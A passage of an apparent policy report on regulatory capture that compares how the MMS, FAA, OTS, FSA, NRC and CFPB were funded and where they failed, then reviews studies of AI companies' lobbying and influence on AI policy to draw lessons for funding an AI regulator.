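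The Minerals Management Service (MMS) also had thin rules for inspections and investigations. The acting inspector general told Congress that four brief subsections governed the inspection programme and five short paragraphs covered investigations after an accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*. The agency relied heavily on companies to report accurately on their own operations.

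In 1991 the MMS began considering whether to require offshore companies to run formal safety-management systems. The industry preferred a voluntary programme, and the programme was still voluntary when the rig exploded. The Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* found that, after companies objected to the cost, the MMS had dropped other proposals that might have improved safety. MMS officials routinely called the companies clients and partners.

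The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 crew members and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in January 2011 that the disaster was preventable. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also found complacency in government. It called for fundamental reform to give the regulator political autonomy and technical expertise. It also recommended that oil companies fund their regulation through fees, so it evidently thought a regulator could safely take the industry's money if it was independent enough in other ways.

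### Splitting the agency and merging it again

Without waiting for the commission, the Interior Department announced in May 2010 that it would split the MMS into three parts. By October 2011, one bureau leased the seabed, another enforced safety, and a separate office collected the royalties. The department also tightened the rules on well control and made safety-management systems compulsory. But GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that restructuring the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Those weaknesses persisted after the MMS was split, so the combined agency's conflict of interest cannot have been their only cause.

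In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, states that the root causes of the 2010 disaster were mainly operational failures by companies, that having two bureaus created needless duplication, and that all existing safety rules remain in force. The commission, however, had blamed weak oversight as well as the companies. The merger does not fully restore the old MMS, because a separate office still handles royalties, but one director now has to both expand drilling and police it. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators after the spill warned that the change could weaken safety and environmental oversight. The energy lawyer Jim Noe disagreed in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore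 Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), saying that the merger came from a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency rather than industry pressure.

The merged agency is also smaller. Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news service, reported that the two bureaus once had 1,500 full-time staff but were down to about 1,000, and that the administration wanted to cut their funding further. The number of offshore structures has also fallen, to nearly 1,300, and the Interior Department counted about 11,980 inspections in 2025, or roughly nine per structure. Even frequent visits are only weak evidence that inspectors understand what they see. Bikales (2026) reported in *Federal safety regulator warns his office can't keep up* that the top offshore safety official in Alaska warned in 2025 that his office lacked the staff to oversee even existing operations.

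The rules may also become looser. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) reported that the department proposed easing its safety requirements for Arctic drilling in August 2026. The same month, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton* reported that the merged agency's acting director was leaving for Halliburton, one of the companies the commission had blamed for the blowout. The move alone does not show that he had favoured the company. Sixteen years after the disaster, the separate royalty office and the written rules have lasted best, while staffing and the separation of safety from leasing have depended on who was in power.

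### Whose failure was Deepwater Horizon?

Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, blames the decision to make one agency responsible for both revenue and safety, and notes that the MMS let companies draft rules that suited them. This is better evidence of capture than the gifts, because it concerns the rules themselves. The abandoned safety proposals are even stronger evidence, because companies openly opposed them and the MMS gave in.

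But voters and politicians also wanted oil production. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how political and social preferences shifted, gradually but markedly, from drilling safety towards production before the spill. The MMS was partly doing what elected governments asked of it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, it is hard to call a regulator captured when it follows a mistaken but popular policy. Capture and political demand overlap as explanations because oil companies helped shape what politicians wanted, and nobody can say how much of the MMS's leniency came from each.

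More inspectors might not have prevented the blowout. Experienced BP and Transocean staff misread the pressure test, and an inspector with a checklist might have accepted their reading. A rule that defined a failed test and required the crew to stop could have helped more, at almost no cost to the budget, but the MMS would have needed engineers good enough to write it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department and made companies show that each installation was safe. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in reporting and working conditions could explain some of that gap.

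A government that hopes AI will bring growth, tax revenue or military power has a conflict of interest much like the one at the MMS, whoever funds its AI regulator. Having separate agencies for promoting AI and regulating its safety would help, but the conflict would remain if both answered to the same minister.

### Aviation's long safety record

The DOT Inspector General credits the FAA, the agency that failed over the MAX, with a historically excellent safety record. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years. In that time they carried people on more than ten billion journeys, and two passengers died, in separate accidents. That period ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA, which also runs air traffic control, already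 had data on thousands of close approaches between planes and helicopters in that area.

Throughout those 16 years, Congress set the FAA's budget and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. A regulator can therefore depend on annual appropriations and delegate work to industry without failing. The record also suggests that close cooperation with industry is not always a sign of capture. Since 1998, the FAA and the airlines have studied accident data together and agreed on safety improvements, and they credit this work with much of the fall in deaths during its first decade.

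The FAA's share of the credit for this safety record is less clear, because other pressures also make flying safer. Airlines and manufacturers lose customers after a crash. An independent board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, and pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA, as Dario Amodei of the frontier AI developer Anthropic has proposed, would start with few of these supports. The American record also excludes both 737 MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines abroad, so it doesn't fully reflect the FAA's worst certification failure in decades.

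The MAX and Deepwater Horizon are notorious because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often tax-funded regulators fail. They also do not show that industry funding would have produced better decisions. Europe's aviation regulator, which gets most of its income from fees, approved the MAX in the same month as the FAA. But it relied heavily on the FAA's work, so its approval was hardly an independent test of fee funding.

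A good safety record can also mislead when disasters are rare. Before April 2010, the MMS could point to decades without a major blowout in American waters, and some politicians took this as evidence that offshore drilling had become safe. Aviation's record is more convincing because it rests on millions of flights a year and the study of near misses. Frontier developers release only a few major models a year, so their regulator would learn more from near misses than from counting disasters, but only if developers had to report near misses.

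## Regulators paid by industry or outside the annual budget

Four regulators funded in other ways offer a partial test of whether different funding would have made the FAA and the MMS tougher. Banks paid for the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and financial firms paid for Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). Nuclear companies pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from the central bank.

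### The Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to license and supervise thrifts, which are banks that mainly make home loans. Thrifts funded the agency through fees they paid twice a year. The largest, Washington Mutual, had assets of over $300 billion and supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). That came to about $30 million a year. If Washington Mutual disliked how the OTS supervised it, it could apply for a different charter, and another regulator would collect the fees.

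In the mid-2000s Washington Mutual moved from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages into much riskier loans. One popular type let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. By the end of 2007, the bank had not verified the borrower's income on 73% of these loans. The bank collapsed on 25 September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought it immediately, so the federal deposit insurance fund lost nothing. The FDIC had estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

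The OTS had known about the bad lending for years. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published in 2011 by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations after a two-year inquiry, reports that the agency identified over 500 "serious operational deficiencies" between 2004 and 2008. "Serious" is too strong for some of them. The inspectors general counted 545 findings from 2003 to 2008. OTS examiners had classed 67 of these as "criticisms", their most serious category, and 380 as lesser problems that still needed correcting. Most of the rest were suggestions. But even 67 criticisms are hard to reconcile with the agency's overall rating of the bank, 2 out of 5, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007.

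A lack of staff cannot explain this leniency. The OTS spent about 18,000 hours on its 2003 examination of Washington Mutual and over 31,000 on each of the two it began in 2007. Examiners found and recorded the problems, but the agency then accepted the bank's promises to fix them. It relied on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had kept those promises.

The OTS took no enforcement action over the bank's lending until 2008, though it issued a formal order over money laundering controls in October 2007. In March 2008 it asked the bank's board to pass a resolution promising improvements. A bank employee drafted the text, which dealt with the immediate shortage of cash but left out the long-standing problems. Two OTS managers objected, but their regional director approved it. In September, 18 days before the bank failed, the OTS signed a stronger agreement with it, after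 the bank had persuaded the agency to drop a requirement for an outside review of the bank's board. The inspectors general thought the OTS should have used its formal powers in 2006 or 2007, though they admitted that nobody can know whether this would have saved the bank.

### Did the fees buy leniency?

The best-known evidence is an email from May 2007, in which the director of the OTS, John Reich, called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent assetwise". Reich told senators that saying "constituent" was a habit from working in Congress. On the role of fees, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded only that "it is possible" that the agency was lenient with Washington Mutual because it feared losing the bank to another regulator. One of the bank's former chief risk officers speculated about whether the OTS could have survived without the bank.

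Washington Mutual's profits provide another explanation. Examiners told the inspectors general that lowering the bank's rating would have been difficult while it was making money and borrowers were repaying their loans. The OTS's handbook warned against this reasoning. The FDIC, which did not depend on the bank's supervisory fees, made the same mistake. Its analysts noticed rising risk in late 2004, but it did not challenge the OTS's rating until 2008.

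Two of the bank's former chief risk officers had also dealt with the OCC, and both found the OTS noticeably more lenient. They had an obvious interest in blaming the regulator. If they were right, though, fees alone can't explain the difference, because bank fees also fund the OCC. The OTS depended more heavily on a single bank, and its leaders were more inclined to trust the managers they supervised.

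The argument over the federal banking agencies' 2006 joint guidance on risky home loans is better evidence of capture than anything about fees. While the agencies were drafting it, Washington Mutual lobbied against strict standards, and OTS officials used the bank's data to argue for looser ones. They lost much of that argument. But after the guidance took effect in October, the OTS told the bank that it was flexible because it mostly used "should" instead of "must". Washington Mutual estimated that full compliance would cut its lending of one major product by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until someone forced the bank to act. The bank then issued billions of dollars' worth of these loans.

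The bank acted with intent, and its regulator sided with it against other agencies, which meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the agency's long promotion of thrifts' interests as regulatory capture. It is uncertain how much the bank changed anyone's mind. One OTS official boasted in an email that the agency had dealt with these loans longer than any other regulator and understood them well, and officials who already believed this would have needed little persuading.

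### When a bank can choose its regulator

Countrywide, one of America's biggest mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007. Inside Mortgage Finance reported the move under the frank headline *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007). Countrywide ran out of cash the following year and had to sell itself to Bank of America. The move came too late to have caused its worst lending, most of which took place under the OCC, and neither agency took public enforcement action against it.

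Such moves are rare. GAO found that less than 2% of American banks switched between federal and state charters from 1990 to 2004, although it warned that losing one large bank could hurt a fee-funded regulator's budget. The low rate doesn't show that the option to switch is harmless, because a bank that gets lenient treatment has no reason to leave. Washington Mutual, for example, never left the OTS. Under Laffont and Tirole's condition, the threat of leaving makes honesty less rewarding even if no company ever leaves.

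The FDIC, a second regulator, might have limited the damage, but the OTS controlled its access to the bank. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was high-risk before it could send in its own examiners, which it could not do without information from inside the bank. In April 2007 it asked to see Washington Mutual's loan files to check compliance with the new guidance, and the OTS refused. The FDIC also had to base the bank's insurance premium largely on the OTS's rating, so Washington Mutual paid a safe bank's premium until the end of 2007. A government that sets up a second body to check its AI regulator's work should give that body its own right to examine models.

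Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over most of its work in July 2011, HousingWire reported. Banks lost one option but can still choose between a federal and a state charter. The Treasury's inspector general reviewed 17 failed institutions and told senators that lax enforcement was not unique to the OTS.

### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

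The FSA supervised almost the whole British financial industry, from global banks to small mortgage brokers. It set its own budget and raised the money through levies on firms, so it did not have to ask Parliament for funds each year. Unlike an American thrift, a British bank could not switch to another domestic regulator.

In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, suffered a run and needed emergency support from the Bank of England. The FSA's auditors published a summary of their review in March 2008. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reported that the supervisors had not followed up on the weakness in the bank's business model as markets changed, and that the team responsible for the bank was too small. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reported that the supervisors had failed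 to keep records of key meetings.

According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel decided eighteen months before the run that Northern Rock deserved the lightest level of supervision, and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three. In under three years, responsibility for the bank passed between three departments, and supervisors held only eight of the regular meetings meant to keep them informed about it. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reported that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted this was unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

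At this stage the FSA blamed poor execution. According to Mondo Visione, the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for the underlying philosophy, which relied on broad principles and made managers primarily responsible for keeping their firms sound. A year later, in March 2009, the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, disagreed. The Turner Review traced the FSA's approach to a mistaken belief that markets largely correct themselves and that managers can judge a firm's risks better than regulators can. If Turner was right, careful supervisors could do everything the FSA asked of them and still miss a failing bank. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was an example.

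### Royal Bank of Scotland and the "regulatory dividend"

RBS ran out of money in October 2008, and the British government put £45.5 billion into it. By December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion. The problem with the bank's supervision was what the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had told its supervisors to do. The FSA's own review, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), found that the supervisors had, with one exception, done roughly what their managers expected. Between 2005 and the bank's failure, they met with it 511 times, including 119 regular meetings.

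From 2006 the FSA offered firms a "regulatory dividend". A firm that had good controls and dealt openly with the FSA could expect fewer reviews, lower capital requirements or more reliance on its own managers. The FSA later concluded that it had been rewarding banks for behaviour that should have been the minimum. RBS received the dividend in 2006 and 2007. The FSA's list of problems for RBS to fix shrank from 42 items in 2005 to 16 in October 2007. By then Northern Rock had collapsed, and RBS had just led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, a deal that helped to ruin RBS. In its letter to the RBS board that month, the FSA deliberately left out the risks of the takeover, which supervisors planned to assess in the second half of 2008.

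The FSA's leaders gave very little attention to whether banks were safe. Between January 2006 and July 2007, its board discussed 61 major topics, and only one concerned the soundness of banks. The board spent much more time on how firms treated their customers, partly because of a series of mis-selling scandals involving pensions and mortgages. Parliament had made the FSA responsible for both, but consumer protection seemed more urgent while banks were profitable.

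The FSA penalised nobody in RBS's top management over the bank's failure. Its lawyers decided that bad commercial judgement was not an offence and that a case would probably fail. They gave the example of RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO. RBS had received little more than "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information before the purchase, but no rule defined how much checking was enough. RBS also did not need the FSA's permission for the deal. An AI regulator that relies on broad principles could have the same difficulty penalising a developer after an accident if nobody had specified beforehand which tests the developer must run.

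### Who wanted a light touch?

The FSA's board argued that its approach had "responded to political pressures" for light-touch regulation. The best evidence for this dates from before the crisis. In May 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that the FSA was impeding business. Callum McCarthy, then the FSA's chairman, wrote to reassure him, citing in the agency's favour that it had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world. The team for RBS was about the same size. In 2006 the minister responsible for the City of London, Ed Balls, said that nothing should endanger "a light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime".

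The FSA had a motive to share the blame with politicians, who had their own motive to use its report against each other. Mark Hoban, a Conservative minister, quoted the report in December 2011 to accuse the previous Labour government of putting dogma ahead of sound regulation. But the speeches and the letter are on record, so this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory.

It is less clear whether the pressure changed what the FSA did. "Light touch" was mainly the politicians' phrase, and the FSA's leaders seem to have believed in their methods. Britain's National Audit Office also praised the agency in 2007, and regulators around the world had agreed on the capital rules that let RBS borrow so heavily. Under the rules that replaced them, RBS would have needed a core capital ratio of 9.5% to operate without restrictions, and the FSA estimated that the bank's actual ratio at the end of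 2007 was about 2%. The FSA probably would have been too lenient even without the speeches. But its report makes a persuasive case that a tougher regulator would have met fierce complaints that it was damaging London's competitiveness, which the law required the FSA to consider.

This worry about competitiveness gave banks some of the power American thrifts had. The banks could not choose another British regulator, but they could move business to New York or Frankfurt, and ministers feared they would. Frontier developers could make a similar threat to any government that wants them to build data centres or offices. Neither a levy nor tax funding removes that threat.

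The levies do not seem to have caused the FSA's weakness. The FSA could have raised them to hire more supervisors, and its failure to do so reflected its priorities. After the crisis, while firms continued to fund it, it added staff and improved its skills, and its fines more than trebled in three years. In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators, one for the soundness of large financial firms and one for conduct. The government kept industry funding for both, so it evidently did not consider the source of the money the main problem.

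### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees on reactors and hourly charges for reviewing applications. Congress still sets the total each year, much as it does for the SEC. Legislators have used this power to demand lighter regulation. In 1998 Pete Domenici, the senator in charge of the NRC's appropriation, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it changed how it regulated. Most of the savings would have gone to nuclear companies, because a smaller budget means lower fees.

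Three years later the NRC made one of its worst decisions, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 it asked operators to check for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to finish by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February.

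In March workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In his view, the staff had also effectively demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this, saying the staff had judged a short delay safe. FirstEnergy shared the blame. It later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the plant, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

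Fees probably do not explain the decision, because FirstEnergy owed the same annual fee for Davis-Besse whether or not the reactor ran that winter, and it could not take the plant to another regulator. The NRC appears to have given too much weight to the company's costs when it did not know how dangerous the plant was. Domenici's threat may have encouraged that attitude, though nothing directly links it to the decision.

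Developers of new reactors make the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too slow and too cautious. They pay around $300 for each hour of its staff's time, so a long review delays their income and increases their bill. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says its first design application cost over $500 million to prepare. Some delays have been the applicants' fault. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because it lacked basic safety information. But fear of blame for an accident also gives the NRC a reason to be too careful, and charging fees to industry has not corrected this.

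Both parties in Congress wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 roughly halved the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors, which moved some of the cost to taxpayers. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. This is a rare case of legislators adding tax money to make a regulator more welcoming to new companies.

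President Trump went much further. An executive order in May 2025 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and the same time to overhaul its regulations. It also required the agency to reconsider the model it uses to estimate harm from low doses of radiation. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. The NRC was formally independent and mostly funded by industry, but this did not protect Hanson or stop the president from setting the agency's priorities.

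Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety evaluation for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. Speed alone is poor evidence of leniency, since the old process may have wasted time. A greater concern is that some developers can now choose their regulator. In another order that May, Trump told the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors itself, and the NRC is supposed to speed up its approval of designs that the department has already tested. A developer could therefore get its first and most important safety decision from an agency that also promotes nuclear power, which is the kind of conflict of interest that the MMS had.

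### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress designed the CFPB's funding to avoid the weaknesses of both fees and appropriations. Banks and lenders do not pay for it, and the appropriations committees do not vote on its budget. Each quarter its director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount he or she considers reasonably necessary, up to a legal limit. That limit was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $823 million for fiscal 2025. This seemed to work for more than a decade. The CFPB survived repeated attempts in Congress to weaken it and, by its own count, won more than $21 billion for consumers.

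Payday lenders argued in court that the arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress had given up its control over public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to be a law that identifies a source of public money and what the money is for. Congress does not have to renew it every year. The US Constitution therefore allows Congress to give an AI regulator long-term funding outside the annual budget.

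The ruling could not protect the CFPB from a director who declined its funding. Mick Mulvaney, its acting director, had already requested no money for one quarter in early 2018, saying the bureau could live on its reserves. In February 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, did the same and told staff to stop almost all their work. The administration then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. All of this happened without any company withholding a fee or any committee cutting an appropriation.

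Congress also kept more control than the design suggested. In July 2025 it used a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate, to lower the limit from 12% to 6.5%. This reduced the maximum for that year to about $446 million. Funding outside the annual process protects an agency from routine bargaining because legislators have to pass a new law to cut it, but a determined majority can do that in a few months.

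The bureau's defenders had more success in court. A federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, blocked the mass dismissals in the spring of 2025. An appeals panel ruled for the administration in August, but in December the full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the law lets the CFPB draw on, meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had not made any since 2022. Jackson rejected this too, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million. The full court heard the main case in February 2026. At that point the CFPB still existed largely because a judge had ordered the administration not to dismantle it, and its leaders had little interest in using its remaining powers.

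### Exit, direction and control of the top job

| Regulator | Who paid | Who set the budget | Could companies leave? | Who pushed for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | Thrifts | The OTS | Yes, by changing charter | Its own leaders and Washington Mutual |
| FSA | Financial firms | The FSA | Only by moving business abroad | Ministers, though its leaders largely agreed |
| NRC | Mostly nuclear companies | Congress | No, until the 2025 order on test reactors | Congress, the president and the industry |
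| CFPB | The Federal Reserve | Its director, within a legal limit | No | The president and the acting director |

Of the four regulators, only the OTS was plausibly weakened by its fees, and its fee-payers could leave most easily. This agrees with Kisin and Manela's statistical evidence on bank fees. A compulsory levy on AI developers would be much safer if no other agency could license them instead and no single developer paid a large share of it. The second condition is hard to meet with so few frontier developers. If five companies split the levy equally, each would supply 20% of the regulator's income, more than Washington Mutual ever did. The regulator would have less reason to fear losing a developer if its budget did not fall when one left or shrank.

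Politicians influenced all the agencies whose companies could not switch to another domestic regulator. Ministers influenced the FSA without changing its budget, and a president redirected both the NRC and the CFPB within months. Whoever appoints and dismisses a regulator's leaders can weaken it more quickly than a legislature can by cutting its funding, because a leader can decline to inspect, to penalise or even to collect the agency's money. Long-term funding still helps because the money remains available when the leadership changes again, whereas an agency that has lost its appropriation has to win it back first.

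Legislators could go further and write some of a regulator's duties into law, such as a minimum number of inspections or a deadline for publishing test results. Such duties gave the CFPB's employees something to defend in court. But Gujarat's experience suggests that rigid inspection quotas waste effort on companies that pose little danger. A duty to inspect also doesn't make a regulator act on the results. The OTS inspected Washington Mutual every year, for more hours each time until 2007, and did almost nothing about what it found.

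## Interviews and document studies of industry influence on AI policy

Researchers who study AI companies' influence on policy interview people close to policymaking, and read news reports, public comments and lobbying disclosures. They seldom get the kind of internal emails and company records that the inquiries into Washington Mutual and the 737 MAX could draw on.

### What 17 experts believed in early 2024

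Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it | Example from the interviews |
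|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings for officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university labs that also need companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
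| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time, and they disagreed about the revolving door. One pointed out that a top aide to the Senate majority leader had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the leader's first forum on AI.

The table shows the opinions of a small, non-random sample, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Visible channels probably also scored higher than hidden ones, since companies talk about China openly in Washington, while few people would know if a job offer had softened an official's view.

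Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but a majority worried that industry influence could lead to weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

Their main remedy is to build technical expertise in government and civil society, including by fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the US government. They also want independent funding for researchers and auditors, stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and a chance for civil society groups to comment before anyone drafts a law. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture.

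Several of these remedies need public money. A government with its own engineers could check what companies tell it, which would help against information management. Engineers would help much less against agenda-setting, because a minister who believes that regulation will make the country lose a race with China may not consult them.

### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to count the ways in which companies influence AI regulation. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" in five categories:

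- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations (4 mechanisms);
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door and officials' stakes in companies (3);
- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone (4);
- elusion of law, such as ignoring a law, misreading it or retaliating against whistleblowers (6);
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, or getting governments to repeat the industry's arguments (10).

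Birhane and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built themselves. The other 75 came from a search for reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by title and sampled from the 181 that remained.

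Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had no match for 35. They settled most disagreements by discussion and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. The final count was 249 instances across all but 11 articles. Influence on public debate was the most common category, followed by elusion of law. Nearly half the articles contained an argument against regulation, most often that it stifles innovation.

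The counts depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from the Reuters search, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news coverage, but they are a poor measure of how much lobbying occurs, because most of it is never reported.

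The definition of capture is also very broad. It includes a company's breach of copyright law even if the company had no influence over any regulator. A minister who sincerely believes that regulation slows growth can count as a government "adopting industry framing". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affect regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is therefore hard to justify, although the list is a useful guide to what an investigator might look for.

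### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. A company could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only it has the staff to produce. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 federal consultations on AI for signs of it.

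The consultations received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed those shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), mass-campaign letters and a few other kinds of file, which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. When tested on about a hundred comments the researchers had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

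Businesses submitted the most comments of any group but cited fairly little evidence. Comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. A comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and nearly ten if it came from a university. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

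Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. They suggest the risk comes from a few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves. Of all the self-citations, 55% came from just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

This is reassuring about one channel, but it leaves much unanswered. "Business" covers any company that commented, not only AI developers. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Counting them separately therefore makes industry look less well prepared than it is. A developer may also cite few publications because its best evidence is unpublished, and officials would then have to take its word.

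Counting citations also can't show whether anyone acted on them. Tran and colleagues could not test outcomes, because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, but Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

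### What companies spend on influence

Lobbying has grown quickly since the interviews. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a watchdog group's review of federal disclosures, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Earlier in the year, six AI and technology companies employed 307 federal lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

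Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, their executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is nearly five times the $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The money helps elect the legislators who would vote on a tax-funded regulator's budget. If Laffont and Tirole are right that companies can go to legislators instead of the regulator, an AI regulator funded by appropriations is exposed to this spending even though no company pays it a fee.

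POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so total spending is a poor guide to which way a company is pushing, and the disclosures are not much clearer. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists 15 pieces of legislation and one agency rule, on export controls, but does not show whether the company supported or opposed any of the bills. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The list includes the federal budget, but that entry mentions an Energy Department programme, not a regulator's funding.

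### Writing rules and enforcing them

Nearly all of this evidence is about how rules are written. In early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules made for general-purpose AI, so Wei and colleagues' interviewees had little to say about enforcement. Tran and colleagues studied consultations, and Anthropic's disclosure mostly lists bills.

The few remarks about enforcement in the interviews used examples from older technology companies. One interviewee said that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and that some rules had gone unenforced for up to ten years because officials did not understand what was happening. The problem was more a lack of capacity than capture by industry, and a better-funded regulator could probably have addressed it.

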